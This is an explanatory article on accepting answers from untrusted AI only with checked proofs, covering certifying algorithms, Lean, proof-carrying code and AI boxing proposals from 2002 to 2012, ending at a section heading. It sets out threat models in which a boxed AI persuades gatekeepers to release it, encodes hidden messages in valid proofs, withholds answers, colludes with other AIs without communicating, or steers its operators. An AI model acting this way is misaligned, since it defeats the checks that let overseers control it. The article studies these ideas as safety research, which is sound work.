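# Accepting answers from advanced AI only with proofs: how the idea developed

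## Why a proof from an untrusted source can be accepted

A proof oracle is an artificial intelligence (AI) that can only answer questions, and whose answers reach people only after a simple, trusted program has checked a proof attached to each one. Writers on AI safety proposed it for machines that might become much more capable than their makers without sharing their makers' aims. People don't have to inspect the machine's motives or follow its reasoning, but they do have to trust the checking program and know exactly what the proof proves. Critics have mainly objected that no proof can settle the questions most worth asking such a machine.

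The checking part of the idea came mostly from outside AI. Computer scientists worked much of it out in the 1980s and 1990s to deal with buggy programs and untrusted code from strangers. Later proposals for AI use the same methods and have some of the same unsolved problems.

### Finding an answer and checking one

Someone who looks for the factors of 8051 by trying the primes in order will fail 22 times before finding that 83 divides it exactly. Someone who receives the pair 83 and 97 from a stranger can check it with one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8300 − 249 = 8051, and the check is just as reliable if the stranger is dishonest or incompetent. The gap in effort between finding factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. If the two factors are well-chosen primes of 300 digits each, no publicly known method on existing computers will recover them from their product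 in a human lifetime, but a laptop can multiply them in well under a thousandth of a second.

Suppose a program reports that 97 is the greatest common divisor of 8051 and 8633. Two divisions confirm that 97 divides both, but not that no larger number does. The program can prove this by supplying two more integers, 14 and −15, because 14 × 8633 − 15 × 8051 = 120,862 − 120,765 = 97. Any number that divides both 8051 and 8633 must divide the left-hand side, so it also divides 97 and cannot exceed it. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses the general form of this example, in which a small change to Euclid's method makes it produce the two extra integers along with the divisor. The user can check the answer without knowing how the program found these integers, or even that such integers always exist.

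The extra integers are a certificate, which is data supplied with an answer so that a checker can confirm the answer without trusting its source. McConnell and colleagues describe the general case, in which a program receives an input *x* and returns an output *y* with a certificate *w*, and a checker accepts or rejects the triple (*x*, *y*, *w*). The checker is sound if it never accepts a triple in which *y* is a wrong answer for *x*. A certificate from an untrusted source can be acceptable because soundness must hold for every possible *w*, including one designed by an adversary.

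A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless, so a checker should also be complete, meaning that for every correct answer there is some certificate it accepts. Safety depends only on soundness. If a sound checker is incomplete, some correct answers can't be accepted, but wrong answers are still rejected. A rejection doesn't show that an answer is wrong, because a correct answer may come with a faulty certificate.

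McConnell and colleagues add two requirements that are hard to define exactly. The checker should be so simple that its own correctness is close to obvious, and the user should be able to understand why an accepted certificate proves the answer. They admit that finding a suitable certificate is still something of an art, and that producing one can take a lot of computation. Their example is testing whether a network stays connected after any two of its points are removed. Programs can decide this in time proportional to the size of the network, but in 2010 the best general method that also produced a certificate needed time proportional to the square of the number of points.

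### Formal proofs and the programs that check them

Multiplication can only confirm factors, but a formal proof can certify any claim that can be stated in a suitable logic. Such a proof is written in a logical language, completely enough that a program called a proof checker can check every step. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held that being checkable in this way is part of what it means to be a proof. In *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), a short note among his computer files, he called it a mathematical disgrace that people debug programs by trying examples, which he likened to verifying a theorem by substituting numbers. He also remarked that he had not given the paper since 1962.

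The proof checker that matters most for AI-generated mathematics is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013 and which is also a programming language. A complete Lean theorem can be very short:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces *a* and *b* as arbitrary natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The part between the last single colon and `:=` is the formal statement, the exact claim to be proved. Here the claim is that adding *a* and *b* gives the same result in either order. The second line is the proof, which applies `Nat.add_comm`, a theorem from Lean's standard library, to these two numbers. If the proof cited `Nat.mul_comm` instead, which is about multiplication, Lean would reject the file because that theorem proves a different claim. The proof covers every pair of natural numbers,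 which testing could not do because there are infinitely many pairs.

Real proofs run to thousands of lines, and people seldom write every step by hand. They use procedures that search for the missing steps, and these procedures are large, complicated and sometimes faulty. Whatever produced a proof, Lean expands it into full detail and passes it to the kernel, the small core of the checker whose correctness everything else depends on. The kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows the rules of the logic. If a bug in a search procedure produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it, so the bug is inconvenient but not dangerous. A bug in the kernel itself could let a false theorem through, so programmers have written independent kernels for Lean, and users can check the same proof with more than one.

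Most Lean proofs in mathematics also use Mathlib, a volunteer-maintained library of definitions and well over a hundred thousand theorems. An author who needs prime numbers or continuous functions uses Mathlib's definition instead of inventing one. This is convenient, and it also makes the definition easier to trust, because many other people have already read and used it.

### What an accepted proof establishes

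When a sound kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, which are the claims the logic takes as given. A Lean file can add new axioms, so a dishonest author could add the desired conclusion as an axiom. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof while an author works on the rest. A built-in command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which reveals both added axioms and any use of `sorry`. Most of Mathlib needs at most three standard axioms.

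A proof checker can accept a proof of a formal statement that differs from the claim somebody had in mind. Lean will accept a proof that every natural number smaller than zero is prime, because there are no such numbers to contradict it. It will also accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0, because subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero by definition. Both proofs are correct, but the symbols have a precise meaning that differs from the one a casual reader assumes. Formalisation is the translation of ordinary mathematics or requirements into a checker's language, and the kernel has no access to the original. A reader can compare the original and the translation at a glance for a two-line theorem, but for a research theorem the comparison may involve hundreds of definitions, each resting on others.

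Accepting a proof does not show that its source is trustworthy. A malicious program can still return 83 and 97 as the correct factors of 8051. Its next answer needs its own certificate, and anything it adds beyond the proved statement is unsupported.

A missing answer is even harder to interpret. If the stranger returns no factors for a large number, the number may be prime, or the stranger may have failed to find the factors or chosen not to share them. A formal proof may also be missing because the statement can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms, a possibility that does not arise with factoring. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that such statements exist in any consistent system of axioms that can express ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. If a machine that is allowed to output only proofs returns nothing, that is therefore not evidence that the statement is false,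 and certainly not evidence that no solution exists.

### Checking one run of a program

Computer scientists had worked since the 1960s on program verification, which aims to prove that a program gives the right output on every input. This was very hard for complicated software, and often still is. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1989) took up the more modest problem of checking whether a program has given the right output on the particular input the user cares about.

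Their checker, as McConnell and colleagues restate the definition, is an efficient program that can make random choices and run the suspect program any number of times on inputs it chooses. The checker accepts with high probability if the suspect program is correct on all inputs, and rejects with high probability if the program is wrong on the input in question. If the program is right on that input but wrong on others, the definition permits either verdict.

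Graph isomorphism shows why the coin tosses help. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of the first can produce the second. According to a grant abstract in the funding database Grantome, a program that answers "isomorphic" can supply the relabelling, which is easy to check. The answer "not isomorphic" has no such obvious proof, so the checker tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs, scrambles its labels, and asks the program whether the result is isomorphic to the first graph. If the two graphs are not isomorphic, a correct program answers every such question correctly. If they are isomorphic, the scrambled copy could have come from either graph, and the program's replies match the coin only half the time. The probability that a false "not isomorphic" passes 20 rounds is below one in a million. This method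 comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a checker gains confidence by questioning a powerful but untrusted prover.

Blum and Kannan mostly checked programs as they were written. McConnell and colleagues instead required the program to return a certificate with every answer, and required the checker to be simple. They came to this position partly because of an embarrassing bug in a software library named LEDA. In 1991 LEDA added a test for planarity, which means that a graph can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. The test used a well-known and correct algorithm, but in 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and his colleague Stefan Näher a graph that it had classified as non-planar, together with a drawing of the graph without crossings. They took some days to find the bug. Users had been accepting "no" answers without proof partly because the algorithm had a good reputation.

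The repaired version returns evidence whether or not the graph is planar. For a planar graph, it lists the order of the lines around each point. A checker uses this to count the regions of the drawing and test Euler's equation, which says that in a connected graph, points plus regions must equal lines plus two. For a non-planar graph, it identifies one of two small patterns in the graph. Every non-planar graph contains at least one of these patterns, which is difficult to prove, but the user does not have to know that theorem. The user only needs to understand that a graph containing either pattern cannot be planar, which has a short proof.

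### Proof-carrying code, step by step

The scheme that most resembles the later AI proposals came from Carnegie Mellon University in 1996. An operating system can run an application's code much faster inside its own protected memory, but a single stray write there can corrupt the whole machine. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed proof-carrying code as a way for the system to establish that such code is safe without trusting its author. (The "kernel" in the title is the core of the operating system, not that of a proof checker.) The code consumer, which runs the code, requires a formal proof of safety from the code producer, which wrote it.

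The consumer begins by publishing a safety policy, which defines what "safe" means. In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the operating system keeps a table with an entry for each user process, made up of two words of memory, a tag and a data word. Users may install code that reads both words of their own entry and overwrites the data word only if the tag is not zero. The policy contains a precondition that expresses this in logical notation: the address in register *r*0 and the address 8 bytes after it are readable, and the second address is also writable if the word at the first is not zero. The policy also contains the rules of logic and arithmetic that a proof may use, and a procedure for turning any program into a claim that needs proof.

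That claim is the verification condition, a formula whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The procedure starts at the last instruction and works backwards, computing at each point what must hold for the rest of the program to run safely. Each read adds the requirement that its address be readable, and each write adds the requirement that its address be writable. A branch adds one requirement for each path the program may take. For a seven-instruction program that adds one to the data word if the tag permits, the resulting condition is that whenever the precondition holds, the addresses *r*0 + 8 and *r*0 + 8 − 8 are readable, and if the word at *r*0 + 8 − 8 is not zero, then *r*0 + 8 is writable.

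The producer now has to prove the formula. The proof is easy, but one step uses the fact that *r*0 + 8 − 8 equals *r*0. This is trivial for ordinary integers. Arithmetic on the processor, however, wraps around at 2⁶⁴, so the equation is guaranteed only if *r*0 already holds a valid 64-bit value. The policy has to include that assumption in its precondition, and the proof has to cite it. Necula and Lee deliberately used awkward code like this to show that low-level optimisation does not hinder the proof.

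The producer sends the machine code and the proof together. The consumer recomputes the verification condition from the code and checks that the proof proves exactly that formula. The consumer must recompute it because otherwise the producer could attach a valid proof about some other program. Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in a notation called the Edinburgh Logical Framework, in which checking a proof amounts to checking that an expression has the right type. Lean's kernel works on the same principle. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C code, short enough, they suggested, for a suspicious programmer to write a replacement. It checked the proof for the table example in 1.4 milliseconds.

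Once the proof passes the check, the code runs at full speed with no further checks. Necula and Lee justify this with a theorem about an idealised processor that tests every memory access and halts if one is forbidden. They prove that a program with a valid proof never triggers such a halt. A real processor doesn't perform these tests, but it behaves identically on any program that would always pass them.

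An attacker cannot get an unsafe program accepted by tampering with the code or its proof. Changing the code usually changes the verification condition, so the old proof no longer fits. If the attacker alters both the code and the proof so that they still match, the new program is also safe. Necula and Lee contrast this with a digital signature, which shows who sent the code but not whether it is safe. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, adds that even trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. With a proof, the consumer has to trust only the checking program and the soundness of the safety policy.

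### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tried the scheme on network packet filters, small programs that examine each incoming packet and decide whether an application wants it. Filters need to be fast because they run for every packet, and safe because they run inside the operating system. The policy allowed a filter to read only the packet and a small scratch area of memory, and to write only to the scratch area. It also protected certain processor registers and prohibited backward jumps, which rules out loops and so guarantees that the filter finishes. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language, the human-readable form of machine code. The sizes below include the code, the proof and a table of symbols.

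| Filter accepts | Instructions | Total size (bytes) | Proof-checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or address-lookup (ARP) packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one destination port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

For filters of this kind, the proof was about three times as large as the code. Producing the proof took 5 to 10 seconds with a theorem prover that Necula and Lee called a toy, so even for these filters, finding a proof took thousands of times as long as checking it. When the prover couldn't complete a proof, a programmer had to help, mainly by adding a fact about arithmetic.

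They then ran the proof-carrying filters, and equivalents built by other methods, on a record of 200,000 packets from a busy university network. The BSD Packet Filter, then the standard method, interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran, and was about ten times slower than the proof-carrying filters. The proof-carrying filters were also about 25 per cent faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts checks into machine code. By Necula's account, they were about twice as fast as filters written in the safe part of the language Modula-3.

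The proof is checked only once, at the start, and the code then runs faster than the alternatives. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the checking time after 1,200 packets compared with the BSD filter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets per second, so even the longest of these took under half a minute.

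Necula and Lee's work won the conference's best-paper award, and its figures show that checking proofs can be fast enough for everyday engineering. They are weaker evidence of how widely the method applies. Necula and Lee chose and wrote all four filters, the longest had 47 instructions, and none contained a loop. Some of the filters' speed came from careful hand-coding that a Modula-3 compiler could not match, although hand-written machine code was acceptable inside the operating system only because of the proofs. The comparison with software fault isolation also required a looser safety rule for that method, which let a filter read past the end of a packet.

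### What proof-carrying code left open

Someone has to write the policy, and the checker enforces whatever they write. The packet-filter policy covered memory access and termination but placed no condition on the filter's result, so a filter that threw away every packet would have passed. Necula and Lee wanted to protect the operating system, and they did. But a proof of safety in their sense does not prove that a program does its job. A policy that required proof of that would need a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do or must never do. A few lines are enough to specify "do not write outside this block of memory". Necula and Lee thought policies could go further than memory safety, for instance by requiring code to release a shared lock before it finishes, but they left the experiments for later.

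The rules of proof are part of the policy and carry the same risk. Necula admitted that he had picked the axioms for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding more as he needed them. A single false axiom could allow a valid-looking proof that unsafe code is safe. For the method to be widely used, everyone's checkers would have to use the same logic, and he expected that choosing it would be difficult.

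Proofs took a lot of work to produce, and no general method can find them all, because the underlying logical problem is undecidable. Loops caused the most trouble, because proving anything about a loop normally requires an invariant, a condition that holds each time the loop comes round, and finding one often takes human ingenuity. Necula and Lee tested a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum for IP packets and contains a single loop. It ran twice as fast as the operating system's standard version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check, but they had to write the invariant by hand. Proofs could also, in principle, grow exponentially with the length of the program, although theirs had not.

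A code producer who struggled to prove a program safe could always add run-time checks, which made the proof easier but the program slower. Necula still doubted that proving finished machine code safe would scale to programs of realistic size. He had more hope for compilers that would build the proof while translating a program from a safe language, so nobody would have to find it afterwards. At the time, he had such a compiler for one small experimental language.

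## Boxed AI that may output only checked proofs, 2002 to 2012

Necula and Lee wanted to protect a computer from a stranger's program. Writers who worried about advanced AI also wanted to protect its users, because an AI that can only produce text may still persuade readers to act for it. By 2010 one of these writers had proposed a remedy similar to Necula and Lee's, a trusted program that blocks every output except a correct answer, but he noticed that even a correct answer can do harm.

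### Why conversation looked dangerous

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle" for an AI that can only answer questions, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. Boxing an AI means isolating it so that it can affect the world only through a narrow, controlled output. An oracle boxed in a sealed room, with a text screen as its only output, sounds harmless.

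In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, began using a role-playing game to test whether a boxed AI could persuade a person to release it. He played the AI, and a volunteer played its gatekeeper, who could release it by granting it full access to the outside world. The gatekeeper earned $10 for refusing. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper in three of five games, according to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

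Five games with volunteers can't show how often a real gatekeeper would give in, and Yudkowsky did not publish the conversations, so outsiders cannot judge his arguments. But he was only a human player, and he won against people who knew what he was trying to do. The Oxford paper adds that a machine could research every reply at length without a noticeable pause, look for each gatekeeper's weaknesses, and offer a world without disease or poverty. Stronger physical confinement would not help against any of this, so somebody had to restrict what the machine could say.

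### An encrypted box with a checker at the exit

Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI alignment researcher, posted two proposals on LessWrong in December 2010 under the name paulfchristiano. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano (2010) imagined that someone has the design of a self-improving AI called Hal. Hal might destroy humanity if set free, but it is clever enough to design an AI that is "friendly", which on the forum meant reliably good for people. Christiano also assumed, optimistically, that a program could certify an AI as friendly. The obvious plan is to run Hal and accept its design only if the program certifies it.

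Even if no person reads Hal's output, Hal still runs on a computer, and computers give off heat and radio waves. Christiano did not want to guess what a superintelligence could do with them. He turned to homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version of RSA, a standard encryption method, shows how this is possible. To encrypt a number, cube it, divide by 33 and keep the remainder, so that 2 becomes 8 and 3 becomes 27. Someone who sees only 8 and 27 can multiply them to get 216, which leaves a remainder of 18, and 18 is the encrypted form of 6. That person has multiplied 2 by 3 without decrypting anything. (Real RSA replaces 33 with a number hundreds of digits long, because anyone can crack the toy version.)

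RSA in this form allows only multiplication. In 2009 the computer scientist Craig Gentry described a scheme that allows any computation. It is secure if a certain problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points, is too hard for computers to solve. With such a scheme, a computer can run an entire program in encrypted form, and the computer's owner learns nothing about the program except its length.

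In Christiano's design, the operators encrypt Hal and run it without decrypting it. Hal writes its proposed AI to an encrypted output channel. After a fixed time, the operators destroy Hal and run the certifying program on the encrypted proposal. They then decrypt a single bit, which shows whether the proposal passed. If it failed, they decrypt nothing else. If it passed, they run the new AI, still encrypted, and decrypt only its output.

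The argument that this box is secure is a reduction, the usual form of proof in cryptography. If Hal, while encrypted, could affect its surroundings in a way that a computer could detect, somebody could use the effect to tell an encrypted Hal from an encrypted harmless program, and so break the encryption. So if nobody can break the encryption, the encrypted Hal has no detectable effect. The argument doesn't cover the secret key, which the operators must use at the end and which might leak as radiation when they do. Christiano suggested handling the key on a quantum computer, or destroying it and using a further cryptographic method to reveal the final message. He also admitted the known schemes were very inefficient.

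Yudkowsky objected to the certifying program instead. He thought it very unlikely that people who still couldn't build a friendly mind themselves would ever be able to prove the friendliness of one built by a hostile superintelligence. The proofs he had in mind were meant to preserve the good intentions of trusted programmers as an AI modified itself, and would not work on a finished mind from an enemy. Christiano replied that the superintelligence would write the proof, so people would only need a formal language in which to say what friendliness is. He conceded that this might be just as hard as the original problem. Another commenter wrote that the problem was choosing the axioms, not proving the theorems.

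Necula and Lee avoided this specification problem by asking only for memory safety, and Christiano later avoided it in much the same way. In a note added to *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, he said that friendliness was not really the core of the post and that the box would suit any problem with a unique answer that a program could verify. The operators would see the answer only if the program verified it.

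Two gaps remained. Christiano himself pointed out that if a problem has several correct answers, the AI can influence people by choosing among them. The AI can also refuse to answer. One commenter thought refusal might be its best strategy, since the operators might then try again with a similar design and more resources.

### A hostile genie behind a filter

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, published later that month, Christiano (2010) tried to close both gaps. He replaced Hal with a genie that is far more intelligent than all human scientists combined and wants to destroy human civilisation. The genie sits in a bottle and can communicate only through a filter, which its owner can program to do anything to its messages. To keep the genie from staying silent, Christiano let the owner either destroy it or release it into another world, from which it cannot affect ours. The genie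 wants to be released even more than it wants to harm humanity, and the owner can summon as many new genies as necessary.

The genie stands for an AI whose goal is to have a reward button pressed before a punishment button. Christiano thought that building such an AI would be much easier than building a friendly one. The goal specifies which button is pressed first because an AI that merely wanted many presses of the reward button might accept punishment now in the hope that a later AI it helped escape would press the reward button over and over.

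The owner asks for something that a program can check, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The simplest filter releases any valid proof and blocks everything else. Christiano rejected this because a valid proof could also contain a threat, or a message that tricks its readers into giving the genie more influence. A theorem usually has many valid proofs, and the choice among them can carry a message. If a proof has 1,000 places where two steps could come in either order, its author can encode 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text, and a proof checker will accept every version. Soundness guarantees that the claim a certificate supports is true, but it does not limit who chooses the certificate or why.

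The danger extends beyond hidden text. Someone who asks for a program that predicts the motion of galaxies may receive one that does so perfectly but is also a destructive AI. In the comments, the user jimrandomh explained that an untrusted source can pick whichever correct answer is "maximally poisonous to you".

Christiano therefore had the filter keep the proof and release only one bit, which tells the owner whether the genie supplied a valid proof. To prevent the genie from signaling through its timing, the filter accepts messages for a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and always reports exactly when the period ends. The owner releases the genie if the filter reports "yes" and destroys it if the filter reports "no". The genie cannot fake a "yes", because the filter has to see a valid proof. It can deceive the owner only by withholding a proof it could have given, and the owner would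 then destroy it.

### Recovering the proof one bit at a time

Having a proof is more useful than knowing that one exists, and the owner can recover one by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, each to a new genie. Suppose that proofs are strings of 0s and 1s, and that the shortest valid proofs of some theorem are 0101, 0111 and 1100. The owner asks for a proof of length 1, then 2, then 3, and the filter reports "no" each time. At length 4 it reports "yes". The owner then asks for a proof of length 4 that begins with 0 (yes), with 00 (no, so it begins with 01), with 010 (yes) and with 0100 (no, so the proof is 0101).

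The proof 0101 is the shortest the genies can find, and the first in alphabetical order among those of its length. If 1100 happens to contain a harmful message, no genie can get it to the owner on its own. The owner would receive 1100 only if the genie asked for a proof beginning with 0 answered "no", and that genie can save itself by showing 0101 to the filter. Christiano wrote that, in a strong sense that is difficult to formalise, a genie has "exactly zero influence" over which solution the owner receives.

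The example took eight questions for four bits, and the simple version always needs about two questions per bit, one to find the length and one to find the digit. The genies therefore need about 200 questions for a string of 100 bits, while trying every such string would mean checking about 10³⁰ of them. The method is still slow. At ten minutes per question, a proof of ten million bits would take 20 million questions, or about 380 years.

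Christiano also sketched a much faster version that would recover a proof of a trillion bits with about 80 questions:

- **Finding the length.** The owner asks whether there is a proof of at most half a trillion bits, and then keeps halving the range. Forty questions are enough, because 2⁴⁰ is slightly more than a trillion.
- **Getting down to one proof.** The owner adds random constraints, for instance that the digits in certain randomly chosen positions must add up to an even number. Each constraint rules out about half the remaining proofs, so if there are a million proofs, 20 constraints leave about one. The owner doesn't know how many proofs there are, but a trillion bits allow at most 2 to the power of a trillion, so the right number of constraints lies between zero and a trillion. Another 40 halvings find it.

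At ten minutes each, 80 questions take a little over 13 hours. In the last round the filter has to release a complete proof, which is safe only if the constraints leave the genie just one proof to send. When jimrandomh objected that so few questions could not pick out the alphabetically first proof, Christiano agreed and said that this version gives a random one instead. A random proof is equally good for his purpose, because the genie doesn't choose it. He vaguely remembered that the idea came from Vazirani, and it appears in a theorem that Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani published in 1986.

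Even if everything works as intended, a typical answer may be dangerous. Christiano suggested that almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity, in which case choosing one at random would not help. A proof of an abstract theorem carries little risk of this kind, but a proof that some molecule kills cancer cells carries more, unless the formal statement also rules out the molecule's harmful effects.

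Several commenters doubted the filter. One, ewbrownv, claimed that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes an unhackable filter impossible, because there will always be statements it cannot handle. Others replied that ewbrownv was confusing finding proofs with checking them. A checker reads one finite proof and accepts or rejects it, whether or not other statements have proofs.

Ordinary bugs in the checker were a better reason for doubt. A user called jsteinhardt estimated that good software has one error per 10,000 lines, after first suggesting one per million. At that rate, a checker of 1,000 lines has almost a 10 per cent chance of containing an error, and the genie would be looking for one. In the discussion of the encrypted box, one commenter proposed using several checkers. If each of two had a 50 per cent chance of an exploitable flaw, an attacker could defeat both only 25 per cent of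 the time. Another commenter answered that nobody could be confident that the flaws were independent, as the calculation requires.

### Why Christiano withdrew the scheme

The protocol relies on every genie choosing its own release over anything it might achieve by staying silent. Yudkowsky questioned this in the comments. He argued that genies in separate bottles might cooperate without communicating, because each could predict that the others were in the same situation and would settle on the same obvious plan. He drew on timeless decision theory, his own account of rational choice, in which an agent takes into account that similar agents will reason as it does.

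The four-bit example shows how little cooperation the genies would need. Suppose they all aim to deliver 1100. The first four answers are the same as before. The owner asks a genie for a proof that begins with 0. The genie has one but sends nothing, and the owner destroys the genie. The owner concludes that the proof begins with 1 and asks for one that begins with 10. This time the answer "no" is true. When the owner asks about 110 and 1100, the remaining genies show the filter 1100, and the filter reports "yes" both times. The owner now has a valid proof that contains a harmful message, and only one genie has made a sacrifice. Another commenter, nshepperd, added that genies with different goals could agree on a message that leads people to build a free AI, which would then pursue a compromise among those goals.

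Christiano at first defended the scheme. He said he had never relied on keeping the genies apart, and would let them talk freely. They would still have nothing to offer one another, because a genie that stays silent suffers the worst possible fate when it could have had the best. Nothing the others did later could make up for that. He accepted that nshepperd's plan would work against genies who valued a share of the world more than release, but said his did not. For example, an AI that wanted only to produce its first paperclip as soon as possible would gain nothing from a later conquest. He also asked what anyone could prove about a rational agent if it might always sacrifice itself for others with completely different aims.

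The user jimrandomh supported him by contrasting the genies' situation with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players both do better by cooperating than by both looking after themselves. He argued that each genie would rather have them all answer honestly than have them all agree to stay silent. But he doubted that a real AI would have such tidy preferences. An AI that took over the world might find some unforeseen way to undo its punishment, and would then have a reason to risk it. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano was assuming people could already give an AI a goal that stays stable while the AI rewrites itself. He considered what they could do at that point a separate topic from boxing. The user DanArmak thought that keeping the goal stable might be the hardest part of building a friendly AI.

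A user called cousin_it agreed with Yudkowsky about cooperation and raised the case of an AI that considers a very wide range of possible worlds outside its box. Such an AI might infer from its own code that humans run many boxed AIs, or that an AI built by aliens could help it, and act on those guesses in ways its owner would never expect. How it responds to the two buttons its owner controls depends on what it believes about them. Christiano later gave the example of an AI that might refuse its reward because it suspects that it is only a simulation, and that someone will press the real button only if the simulated AI refuses.

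In a note added to the post, Christiano compared his argument to what he saw as a well-known mistake about Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the person to take both. The contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the second, yet people who take only the second almost always leave much richer. Christiano thought a rational agent should take only the second box. His case for honest genies had the same form as the case for taking both. It held that each genie should secure its own release because what the other genies do is already settled. Since he rejected this reasoning in Newcomb's problem, he could not consistently rely on it for the genies.

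Wei Dai, who had earlier discussed similar escape scenarios with cousin_it, raised a further objection about two years after the post. A genie might commit to cooperating before it has found a proof, when it doesn't yet know whether it can win. In the four-bit example with honest answers, five of the eight genies cannot win, because the owner asks them for proofs that do not exist. Before it begins to search, a genie might therefore estimate its chance of release at three in eight. If a joint plan offered a better chance of something it valued equally, it would do well to commit to the plan, and to keep its word even after finding a proof that would have freed it. The prisoner's-dilemma comparison leaves this out because it covers only genies that already know they can win.

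Wei Dai also remarked that Christiano seemed to have changed his mind already after learning more about decision theory. Christiano replied, "I've learned much since writing this post. This scheme doesn't work." The post now has a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all", which refers readers to Wei Dai and cousin_it. Christiano thought that the original problem was stated too vaguely to have a definite answer, but that the encrypted box had held up surprisingly well.

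Neither commenter proved that real AIs would conspire in this way, and Wei Dai's argument works only if an escape would give a destroyed genie something as good as release, which Christiano had tried to rule out by assumption. But the owner needs a guarantee that the genies won't conspire, and Christiano could no longer offer one. Cooperating genies still can't make the filter accept an invalid proof, so whatever the owner recovers is a correct proof of the theorem. However, the owner can't be sure that the genies didn't choose that particular proof, so it is no safer than a proof released directly, despite the enormous trouble taken to obtain it.

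An owner who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can stop after the first "yes" and never see the proof. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a LessWrong post from 2022, returns to this simpler design, in which the checker releases one bit and discards the proof. The post extends it to every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have certificates that a program can check quickly. A "no" still means little, since the AI may have failed or refused. For many practical problems, one bit is not enough. If the certificate is a molecule with certain properties, for example, the checker discards it, so the owner learns that such a molecule exists but still has to find it.

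### Checkable answers in the 2012 oracle paper

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined oracles in general, with or without proofs. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which summarises the longer paper's methods, argues that the oracle approach is worth trying. It says that political and religious groups would disagree completely about what a safe independent AI should want, but could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

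Checking has a more modest role here than in Christiano's scheme. Operators use it to estimate how trustworthy the oracle is, so that people can rely on the answers they have not checked. The operators ask only questions they could answer themselves, given enough time, and then thoroughly check perhaps a thousand of the answers. They must choose these at random after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that could guess which questions were tests might be honest only on those.

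If all 1,000 answers pass, the operators can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 answers are wrong. That error rate would be good for an encyclopaedia, but an oracle that gave one disastrous false answer in a million would pass the same test 99.9 per cent of the time. A proof filter checks every answer, so it does not miss rare errors through sampling, but it can only be used where proofs are available. Neither method catches a correct answer chosen to do harm.

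The paper also proposes limiting the oracle to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which would slow down any attempt at persuasion. Each answer carries at most 1.6 bits of information, compared with roughly 10 for a probability given to three significant figures. But the more detailed answer may save the operators several further questions, each of which would give the oracle another chance to pass a secret message. A short answer can also be false, whereas the "yes" from Christiano's filter, which also released very little, was backed by a proof.

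When nobody can check an answer, the operators could ask several different oracles the same question and prevent them from communicating. A lie would succeed only if all of them told the same one, which is unlikely, according to the paper, if their designs differ and none knows what the others want. Yudkowsky had already criticized this hope in the case of the genies, since sufficiently intelligent machines might converge on the same lie without communicating. His objection is more serious for the Oxford proposal than for Christiano's, because oracles that conspire can get people to believe something false, while the genies' owner still gets a valid proof even if they conspire.

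Some of the remaining dangers described in the paper would persist even with a perfect proof checker. People might become so dependent on an oracle that they would not dare to turn it off, and reliable answers would make this more likely. An oracle could steer human development by choosing what to reveal. It could also supply brilliant technology with an undetectable flaw, which a proof would exclude only if somebody had thought to rule it out in the formal statement. According to the paper, physical confinement is already well understood, so further work on it is likely to yield little, and tests of the oracle's behaviour are too uncertain to rely on. The paper identifies the most room for progress in controlling the oracle's goals, the problem that a proof filter was supposed to make it unnecessary to solve.

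## The objection that a safe proof oracle is useless, 2012 to 2022

By 2012 Christiano had given up on safely recovering whole proofs from a hostile machine, but the simplest version of his filter, which releases a single bit and discards the proof, had survived the criticism. Critics then questioned how useful that bit would be.

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents the question as a dialogue between Alice, who thinks an AI that only answers questions must be fairly safe, and Bob, who doubts it. The title refers to Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive most ordinary mathematics. The dialogue is undated, but it first appeared on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, and *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* dates Arbital's best material to about 2015 to 2017. Yudkowsky left the second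 half in note form, so some of Bob's arguments are only one line long and need filling in.

### How Alice's oracle shrinks

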